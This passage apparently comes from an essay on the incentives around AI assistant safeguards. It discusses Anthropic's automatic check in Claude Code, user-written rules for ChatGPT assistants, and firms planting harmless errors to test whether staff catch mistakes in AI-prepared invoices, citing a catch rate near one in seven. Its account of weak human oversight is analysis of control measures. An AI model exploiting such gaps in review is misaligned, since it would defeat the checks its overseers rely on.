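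Providers sometimes take on the cost. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the tokens that its automatic check uses in Claude Code. But customers notice this safeguard because it removes interruptions, and Anthropic says that business users who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. A list of the emails an assistant decided to ignore would be harder to sell, since it gives people more to read and mostly confirms that nothing happened.

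Users are also largely responsible for setting the limits. Two days after dots reached Plus subscribers, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advised owners to give their assistants instructions first. The advice is sensible, but each new owner has to guess what might go wrong, without OpenAI's view of the problems across all its customers.

In a company, the person who reviews the work may not be the one who benefits from it. If a manager's AI assistant prepares invoices overnight, a colleague in accounts may have to check them, which makes the manager's subscription look like better value than it is. The firm can test this checking by planting a few harmless mistakes in the invoices and counting how many the colleague catches. If she catches close to one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, taking some permissions away from the assistant will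 probably do more good than telling people to read more carefully.
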